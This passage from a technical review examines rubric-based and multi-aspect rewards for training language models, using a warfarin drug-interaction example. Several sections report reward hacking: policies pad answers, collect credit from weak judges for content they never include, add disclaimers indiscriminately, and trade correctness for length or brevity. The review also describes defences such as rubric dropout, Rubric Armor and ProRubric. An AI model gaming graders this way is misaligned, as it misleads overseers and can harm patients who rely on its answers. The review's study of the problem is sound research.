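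Although the list was incomplete, much of it was redundant for predicting preference labels. When the researchers fitted the weights to each dataset's own labels, four judges matched 69.5% to 74.3% of held-out labels using all 87 attributes. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

### Keeping the scores apart

Asking for one aspect per call has the best support. Sunkavalli tested this on six inexpensive LLM judges. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same essays, and five of the six judges showed a reduction. The test was not part of the registered plan, but its result agrees with the crowd experiment. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes separate calls as a common set-up for open-ended tasks, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them in its main runs to avoid halo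 effects. Separate calls cost more, since five aspects need five calls, and a judge may still form the same general impression each time.

If a developer has only ratings that were given together, a statistical correction may help. Ito and Kashima added each worker's general impression of a text to the model that combines the ratings. With five to ten workers, this gave better estimates of the reviews' underlying quality, but the results for individual criteria were inconsistent.

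There is less evidence that anchored scales, which describe what each mark means, reduce the halo effect. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed prompts made judges' scores steadier when the wording of the prompt changed. But steadier scores aren't necessarily more separate, and HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness marks were nearly interchangeable even though raters were given written descriptions of the marks. The length of the scale also affects how closely scores match those of experts. GPT-4's average rank correlation with the SummEval experts was 0.339 on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 from 1 to 10, and 0.383 from 1 to 100, where it gave scores such as 90 and 95 far too often.

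Editing answers can show whether an aspect score measures what its name suggests. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 types of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect, and found that LLM judges confused one criterion with another.

A good test also needs edits that should not change the verdict, because otherwise a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit would look perfectly sensitive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or format, while others made the claim broader or more certain, and human annotators confirmed which edits should change the verdict. When the researchers set the cut-offs so that every judge was stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless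 edits but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have changed it. The stability figure alone would be misleading, since a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable.

A developer could test the warfarin scores in the same way. Replacing the false claim in the long answer with a correct one of similar length should raise its correctness score and leave completeness almost unchanged. Adding the warning signs of a bleed to the short answer should raise its completeness score and leave correctness almost unchanged. Rewording either answer should change neither score. If correcting the false claim raises both scores by the same amount, the completeness score is partly measuring correctness.

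## Do checklists and rubrics work better than one score?

A judge who scores an answer for correctness has to weigh everything in it at once. A rubric breaks the job into small questions specific to one prompt, such as whether an answer to the warfarin question warns about bleeding. The judge decides yes or no on each question, and a formula turns the decisions into a reward. Researchers often call a rubric of simple yes-or-no questions a checklist.

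### Writing and marking a rubric

Experts write the most trusted rubrics, but at great expense. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric items, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). For training, developers usually have a language model write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a list of weighted items in four categories. Essential items are facts or safety checks that an answer must include. Important items cover key reasoning and completeness, optional items cover style and extra depth, and pitfall items cover common mistakes. If brevity matters, the instructions make it an optional item.

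According to *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), each checklist item should be objective and cover a single requirement, because undeserved credit often does more harm in reinforcement learning than credit wrongly withheld. The paper compares two ways of writing checklists, with GPT-4o as the judge. Checklists written from the instruction alone seemed more natural, but GPT-4o gave higher overall ratings to those written by a model that had also seen candidate answers.

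An LLM judge then reads the prompt, the answer and the items, and gives a short explanation and a verdict for each item. Let $w_k$ be the weight of item $k$, negative if the item describes a fault, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the item is true of the answer and 0 if not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) define the reward as

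$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer's score is the combined weight of the merits it has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The table shows this calculation for the two warfarin answers.

| Item | Weight | Answer A (short) | Answer B (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
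| Names a safer painkiller | 3 | No | Yes |
| Describes the warning signs of a bleed | 3 | No | Yes |
| Claims that spacing the doses removes the risk | −5 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 10/16 = 0.63 | 11/16 = 0.69 |

The long, dangerous answer wins because its two extra merits earn it 6 points and its false claim loses it 5. A penalty above 6 would put the short answer ahead, and other aggregation rules can prevent merits from offsetting a dangerous fault. If the rubric lacked the fourth item, which penalizes the false claim, the long answer would score a perfect 1 and the short one 0.45.

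Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the group contained only the two warfarin answers, the long one would have an advantage of +1 and the short one −1, even though their rewards differ by just 0.06. GRPO calculates advantages from the total reward, so the separate verdicts are combined into a single score before they affect training.

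### From safety rules to a rubric for every prompt

In 2024, Mu and others introduced rule-based rewards, which describe safe behaviour as a set of small statements that a developer can combine. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the method made models refuse far fewer harmless requests without making them less helpful.

These rules covered one area of behaviour. *Rubrics as Rewards* extended the idea to questions that each need their own rubric. These questions have reference answers, but no program can check the answers given to them. The paper replaces its baseline, an overall rating from an LLM judge, with a weighted sum of the verdicts on the rubric items. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also lists a version that combines the items implicitly instead of using a fixed sum.

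The checklist method needs no reference answer because it takes the items from the user's instruction. An LLM judge checks some items, and a program checks those that are easy to verify automatically, such as a word limit. The weighted scores then determine which answers count as preferred for DPO. According to Chen and colleagues, this was the only method in the comparison that improved results on every benchmark. Following instructions is a favourable case for checklists, since the instruction already contains many of the items. Even so, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that in early experiments the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

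### Credit for things an answer does not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues studied this kind of reward hacking by training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B marked the answers against rubrics, and the runs in each field were otherwise the same. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers on the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. On answers the Qwen model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

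Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for new credits, which are items that the training judge had failed in the policy's previous answer but passed in its latest one. They then calculated the share of these credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

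With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, and by the end most of the new credit the policy gained was undeserved. Larger policies had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

Scores on HealthBench, which were graded by a different judge, GPT-4.1, using rubrics written by physicians, support this result. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 by step 450.

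It is less clear how many of the credits given by the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, were wrong. Some that the panel rejected may have been deserved, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical experts about as closely as the panel members did. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

The wrongly credited items fell into three groups of similar size:

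- **Partial credit treated as full (36%).** If an item required a warning about bleeding and an explanation of the cause, the judge might accept the warning alone.
- **Implied content treated as stated (35%).** The judge filled in something that the answer never said.
- **A related point treated as the required one (29%).** The judge might accept a general remark about side effects where the item required bleeding.

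The judges already had instructions to reject an item if any required part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular item, deleting everything that satisfied the item and leaving the general remarks. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. In one example, an item required the chatbot to ask where the patient lived, and the judge gave credit to an answer that only noted that guidelines differ between regions. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but that is unlikely to explain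 such high rates.

A developer who can't afford a panel may be able to tell when to stop training by another measure. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write what rubrics require without being given them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. The untrained model scored 0.75 on medical rubrics when given them, but the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above about 0.38 without them. The model could already produce most of the required content, but it couldn't reliably predict which content each rubric would require.

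### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average marks without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

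| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. GPT-5.4, as the only judge, also compared all four trained policies with the untrained model, again without the rubrics. In its scores, training with the stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but GPT-5.4 still rated the untrained model higher in both fields.

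The instructions for the comparison without rubrics listed the first five qualities in the table and told the panel to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model, and no people judged the answers. The drop in correctness is harder to dismiss, because the researchers also extracted the factual claims from the answers and found more false ones as training went on. This seems to be mostly because the answers got longer. For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more rubric items about including something tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated (−0.01). The number of false claims still matters, because a patient could be harmed by acting on any one of them.

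Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 rubrics, and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. After training, the share of inclusion items the policy satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Their share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

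This imbalance is natural because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but can't foresee every way an answer could be wrong. The long warfarin answer would lose credit for its false claim only if the rubric included an item about that claim or a general item against medical errors. A general item works only if the judge recognises the error. Items against padding have a similar weakness. In *Autorubric*, a paper about software for marking with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The model identified 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long.

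The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics that put more weight on penalizing faults, and they ran each setting only once. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model 57% of the time, excluding ties, versus 82% on the original prompts. HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on penalizing faults, and the researchers consider the smaller effect consistent with their explanation. But the policy was trained on the other rubrics, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't have affected its responses.

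### Making a rubric harder to exploit

Shan and Shao describe this kind of hacking as overfitting to one fixed rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent it by hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining items, so the rewards stay comparable.

In GRPO, dropout doesn't change an answer's expected advantage, apart from a scaling factor that the algorithm removes. It does add noise. If each item has a chance $f$ of being hidden, the variance of the answer's lead over its group, before rescaling, is

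$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2,$$

where $d_k$ is how far the answer's mark on item $k$ is above the group's average. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points because of a single item worth 6, and another leads by 6 because of six items worth 1 each. If half the items are hidden on average, both leads average 3. But the first is always 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.2. A policy that relies on one trick therefore gets a less consistent signal than one that improves in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

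GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen models' outputs during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their quality on separate tests. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late average" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| | Best score, full rubric | Best score, half hidden | Late average, full rubric | Late average, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
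| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a model that scored higher than the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful when developers can't afford a strong judge to find that peak. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine when half the items were hidden. Each setting had only one run.

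Near-duplicate items weaken dropout. If three items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar items as a group brought further gains for every model size in both fields. Giving more weight to the items on which a policy's answers differ most had the opposite effect. In medicine, it lowered the late average to 27.0%, below the result with no intervention. The researchers suspect these are often the items the policy is learning to exploit.

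A developer can also rewrite the items as the policy changes. After each stage of training, Fan and Yoon use the policy's answers to find and clarify vague items, accepting a new wording only if it improves agreement with reference judgements. They also give more weight, within strict limits, to groups of items that the policy often fails. To prevent credit for missing content, the judge marks each item on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest mark is used. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with GRPO using a fixed judge, and scores on the hardest HealthBench questions were about 2.5 to 3.2 points higher. The method also adds pairs of prompts that differ in one fact and a separate reward for answers from which another model can recover the key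 facts, so these gains don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Another approach is to look for gaps in the rubric and fix them before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an answer that satisfies every item but has a serious fault. The same model, prompted separately for each role, then checks that the fault is real and revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The warfarin rubric without its fourth item has the same kind of gap, which an answer like the long one would expose.

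The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best previous method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Almost all of this gain came from better items, since the number of items hardly changed. Having the attacker write a deliberately bad answer was important, because accuracy reached only 71.7% when it merely described possible faults. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that controlled for length or style. These results also came from LLM judges, so they don't rule out faults that the judges share.

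Training on rubrics can raise rubric scores without making answers longer, at least in short training on prompts with detailed instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such prompts, each with about seven rubric items written by experts. Their software makes a separate judge call for each item, partly to limit the halo effect. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer became 33% shorter, falling from 1,097 to 733 tokens. However, these figures come from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen using the same 81 prompts, and length showed no clear trend over the full training run. When a second judge scored newly generated answers, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were better in ways that the rubrics left out.

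### Are rubrics better in theory?

Beyond claiming good results, Chen and colleagues call rubrics "a structurally superior interface between human values and machine optimization" in their survey and argue on theoretical grounds that single scores must fail. One of their main arguments is a theorem by Gupta and others that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some true measure of quality has no correlation with scores based on those criteria.

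A four-item rubric shows why. Four yes-or-no verdicts can divide answers into at most 16 groups, and every answer in a group gets the same reward. If the differences that users care about all occur within the groups, the reward can't reflect any of them. This argument counts against fixed rubrics at least as much as against single scores, and the survey later uses the same theorem to show that fixed rubrics have limits. The argument supports changing the criteria to suit each task, which *Rubrics as Rewards* and the checklist method already do. But it doesn't show that a rubric written for one prompt will contain the right items, or that a reward model without a list of criteria would do worse.

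The survey's second argument has the same problem. Zhang and others found that reward hacking is most harmful when a reward doesn't distinguish excellent answers from good ones. The survey presents this as a weakness of single scores, but acknowledges that yes-or-no items also lose precision near the top of the scale. Two excellent answers may both satisfy every item. The survey also argues that rubrics preserve separate feedback for each quality, but a method that adds up the verdicts before updating the policy discards that feedback.

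The practical evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a study of expert legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while comparing answers in pairs reached 0.91. In another study, rubrics written without much care lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better answer from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. In a third, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average, which suggests that a rubric's usefulness depends heavily on who writes it.

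Few experiments compare a rubric with a good single-score reward model on equal terms. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* compared rubrics with other rubrics or with an untrained model, so they show that policies can hack rubrics, but not that rubrics are easier to hack than overall scores. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, *Rubric Armor*'s repaired rubrics chose the better answer 78.7% of the time. The reward model that *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained on helpfulness ratings alone had reached 84.2% two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different language models and the reward model needed thousands of human ratings, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the structure of rubrics makes them better.

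Shan and Shao's case for rubrics is easier to defend. People can read a rubric and change what it rewards. Because the rubric items were written in plain language, Mahmoud and colleagues could see that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, whereas finding out what a reward model had learned about length or jargon took specially edited answers. A pharmacist who read the warfarin rubric could notice that it didn't penalise false reassurance and add an item for that before training began.

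## How should several aspect scores be combined?

A pharmacist who adds an item to the warfarin rubric also has to decide how to combine its score with the others. Most developers add the scores together. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of training methods, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese language model. Its developers combined automatic checks of correctness, learned reward models and a reward for length, with an explicit weight on the length reward. Shen and colleagues note that such weights need tuning by hand and that the summed rewards can push the model being trained in conflicting directions.

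How the two drug answers rank depends on the aggregation rule. Answer A scores 4 for correctness and 2 for completeness, while answer B scores 2 for correctness and 4 for completeness.

| Rule | Answer A (short) | Answer B (long, with a false claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Correctness of at least 3, then completeness | Passes, with 2 | Rejected |

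The last two rules both choose A, but only the floor rules out B no matter how complete it is. Under the weighted sum, B trails by 0.8, so if the scale went beyond 4, a completeness score of 7 would put B ahead despite its false claim. But the floor treats an answer that falls just short of it like one that is entirely wrong, and if every answer in a training group fails, the policy gets no signal about which was closest.

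### When easy criteria pay for a missed one

Trading a critical item for easy ones is a form of reward hacking, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured its effect on medical answers. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. An LLM judge not used in training then scored the model's answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

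Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about a point. A policy could therefore omit the key recommendation, mention one more medical term and still receive a higher reward.

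Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups and gives an answer credit for a group only if it satisfies every item in it. In the warfarin rubric from the previous section, one group could contain the warning about bleeding and the absence of the false claim about spacing doses, with a combined weight of 10. Another could contain the safer painkiller and the warning signs, with a combined weight of 6. The short answer satisfies only the first group and still scores 10/16, or 0.63. The long answer satisfies only the second, so its score falls from 0.69 to 0.38.

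Grouping also makes the policy's gain from improving on one item depend on the other items in the group. If the policy's successes on different items are independent, the gain is proportional to the probability that it satisfies all the other items. A policy that avoids the false claim 10% of the time would receive, on average, 10% of the group's weight by always adding the warning. ProRubric gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

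The table compares medical policies trained with different rewards, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, items reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
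| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

New weights and shorter answers made almost no difference, but every reward that stopped giving credit for items one at a time helped. Partial credit for each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did the simplest alternative, in which the judge read the whole list and gave one overall rating. In medicine, using a checklist to guide an overall judgement seems to work at least as well as adding up its verdicts with a formula. In science, where items often require a full derivation, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the methods that kept the original items.

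Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal between rubric scores and quality, and blamed rubrics that omit important faults. The new experiment shows that aggregation matters even when the rubric items stay the same. However, grouping the items recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so omissions could still explain much of the rest. ProRubric also adds its groups together, which still gives the model a reason to write more. After training, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000, and judges without a rubric disagreed about whether they were better than those from before training.

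A model trained only to imitate example answers from the same dataset, without any of these rewards, scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model. Its HealthBench score was about as high as ProRubric's. However, imitation lowered scores on a test of graduate-level science.

### Floors under some aspects

A constraint takes the critical aspect out of the sum. The developer maximises one aspect while holding the others above a limit, an approach that reinforcement learning researchers used before language models. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply it directly to preference pairs that raters have labelled separately for each aspect. With two aspects, their method (MOPO) solves

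$$\text{maximise } P_{\text{main}} - \tau\,\text{KL} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{other}} \geq b.$$

Here $P_{\text{main}}$ is the average probability that a rater judging only the main aspect prefers the policy's answer to a comparison answer, and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the same probability for the other aspect. The KL term is the usual penalty for drift, and $b$ is the floor.

To solve this, the algorithm multiplies the other aspect's score by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the main one. It raises $\lambda$ when the policy is below the floor and lowers it when the policy is above. Training still uses a weighted sum at every step, but the developer chooses the floor and the algorithm finds the weight. This is useful when a developer knows what level of safety is acceptable but not how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth.

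Because the floor applies to an average, it can't rule out a single dangerous answer, as a check on each best-of-n candidate could.

Estimates from limited data can also make a policy look safer than it is. To guard against this, MOPO reweights the answers, within a limit, to make the constrained aspect look as bad as possible, then applies the floor to that pessimistic estimate. But Agnihotri and colleagues don't know suitable floors in advance, so they regularly reset the floor to a fraction of the level the policy recently reached. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that only just met each new floor could fall to 81% of its original level after two resets.

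The table shows one test, in which separate reward models scored a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on three aspects. MODPO combines rewards using weights, and PARM takes weights from the user.

| Training method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

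MOPO did better than PARM on two aspects but worse on harmlessness, where a minimum score would matter most. In tests with two aspects, some of MOPO's leads were no larger than the variation between runs. With the small phi-1.5 model, for example, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.28 and 0.24, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05.

### Weighting an item by how well it separates answers

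A rubric item that checks for a warning about bleeding can't help rank a group of answers if they all include the warning, however many points the item carries. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that 52% to 81% of rubric items, depending on the dataset and model, got the same verdict for every answer in a group.

Their method comes from exam design. Item response theory treats each question as evidence about a student's ability, and allows questions to differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones. For a rubric item with difficulty $b$ and discrimination $a$, the probability that an answer of quality $z$ passes is

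$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and the item, and it keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, assuming in advance that most answers are near zero.

Suppose a rubric has two items worth one point each, with difficulties of 0 and 2 and a discrimination of 1. Under a sum, an answer that passes only the easier item gets one point, and so does an answer that passes only the harder one. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the new method gives them rewards of about 0.43 and 0.61, respectively. In the model, passing the harder item is stronger evidence of quality, even though that answer failed the easier one.

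With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy, the method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more rubric items than GRPO with a weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. It did 0.2 points worse with a smaller Qwen model and 0.1 points better with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each result comes from a single training run. The reductions in judging and training time are more convincing. When the method judged only the half of the items predicted to be most informative, it came within 0.1 points of GRPO with every item judged. On medicine and science, judging half the items made each training step 24% to 29% shorter than judging all of them with the same method.

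The test score counts satisfied rubric items, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a similar score could rise while medical answers got worse. But Yazdani and colleagues' policies wrote shorter answers than the GRPO policies, so padding is less likely to explain their gain.

A more basic limitation is that the method assumes every item measures the same underlying quality. The long warfarin answer would pass the items on completeness and fail the one on the false claim, so the method might treat its dangerous error as a slip in an otherwise good answer. The reward also does not use the points that the rubric's writers assigned. An item about a fatal interaction can be vital to patients but do little to distinguish between the current answers. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need to be modeled with more than one quality.

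### Putting the aspects on the same scale

A weight has little meaning if the scores use different scales. Suppose correctness runs from 0 to 4 and completeness from 0 to 100. The short warfarin answer might score 4 and 50, and the long one 2 and 100. With equal weights, their totals are 54 and 102, so completeness almost entirely decides the result.

*GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward separately within the group of answers and then adds the results, whereas GRPO adds the rewards first and rescales the total. In this example, the short answer gets +1 for correctness and −1 for completeness, and the long answer gets the reverse. With equal weights they tie again. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for completeness, the short answer scores 0.4 and the long answer scores −0.4.

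*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, explains that rescaling the total can also erase differences. Suppose two answers face two yes-or-no checks, and the worse answer fails both. GRPO gives the answers advantages of +1 and −1 whether the better one passes one check or both. GDPO gives ±1 if it passes one and ±2 if it passes both, then rescales across the whole training batch, which keeps that ratio. In an experiment on software tool use, *GDPO* reports better results than GRPO for both correct calls and correct format.

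GRPO can already turn a tiny gap in the total reward into a large difference in advantage, and scaling each aspect separately can cause the same problem within every aspect. In a group of two answers, the gap between brevity scores of 3.00 and 3.01 would count as much as a gap between 0 and 4.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) applies separate scaling to unnamed aspects. Its preference model learns three dimensions from ordinary preference pairs. Comparisons along each dimension can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. During training, the method averages each answer's comparisons with the other answers in its group, rescales these averages separately for each dimension, and adds them using weights that depend on the prompt, much as ArmoRM's gate does.

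The method also checks whether the policy is exploiting one dimension. It measures how much of the variation between answers comes from each dimension and compares these shares with those at the start of training. If one dimension's share grows too much, the method reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the drift penalty.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. Three changes to the method show where the gain came from:

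- Using one dimension instead of three lowered the win rate to 44.2%.
- Scaling all dimensions together lowered it by about 4 points and made answers about 30% longer.
- Turning off the monitor cost 3.7 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five.

Most of the improvement therefore came from using several dimensions, and less came from scaling them separately. These results come from one starting model and an LLM judge.

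Umer and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why their method resists reward hacking. Under the theorem, a policy that improves on one dimension and gets worse on the others will get a lower total score if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. This is true of any weighted sum, so the theorem doesn't show that their method has a special advantage. The three learned dimensions are also of little use to someone who wants to set a minimum score for correctness, because nothing guarantees that any of them measures it. Umer and colleagues describe the dimensions only loosely, for example as factual accuracy versus fluency.

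### Aspects that fall while the total rises

Training on a combined reward can make one aspect worse even though that aspect counts towards the total. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested their own method and nine existing ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights, constraints and weights that change during training. They used each method to train three small models on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another aspect improved.

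General instability in training doesn't explain most of the loss. The same model ended with 53.5% of answers correct when trained on accuracy alone and 35.9% when trained on all three rewards with fixed weights. Other tasks showed similar trade-offs. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness score rose, presumably because such a short summary has little room for false statements, but they covered almost nothing.

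Lu and Jiang explain the conflict with covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. If $r_m$ is the score for one aspect and $s$ is the combined score, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the average of $r_m$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \eta \sum_j \lambda_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the weight of aspect $j$. The covariance is calculated over the policy's current answers to the same prompt and averaged over prompts.

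Suppose correctness and brevity each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.6, because shorter answers tend to be less correct. If correctness has a weight of 0.3 and brevity 0.7, the covariance between correctness and the total score is $0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = -0.12$. Training then makes answers less correct, even though correctness has a positive weight. With equal weights, the covariance is +0.2 and correctness improves. The covariance can change as the policy does, so weights that improve correctness early in training may reduce it later.

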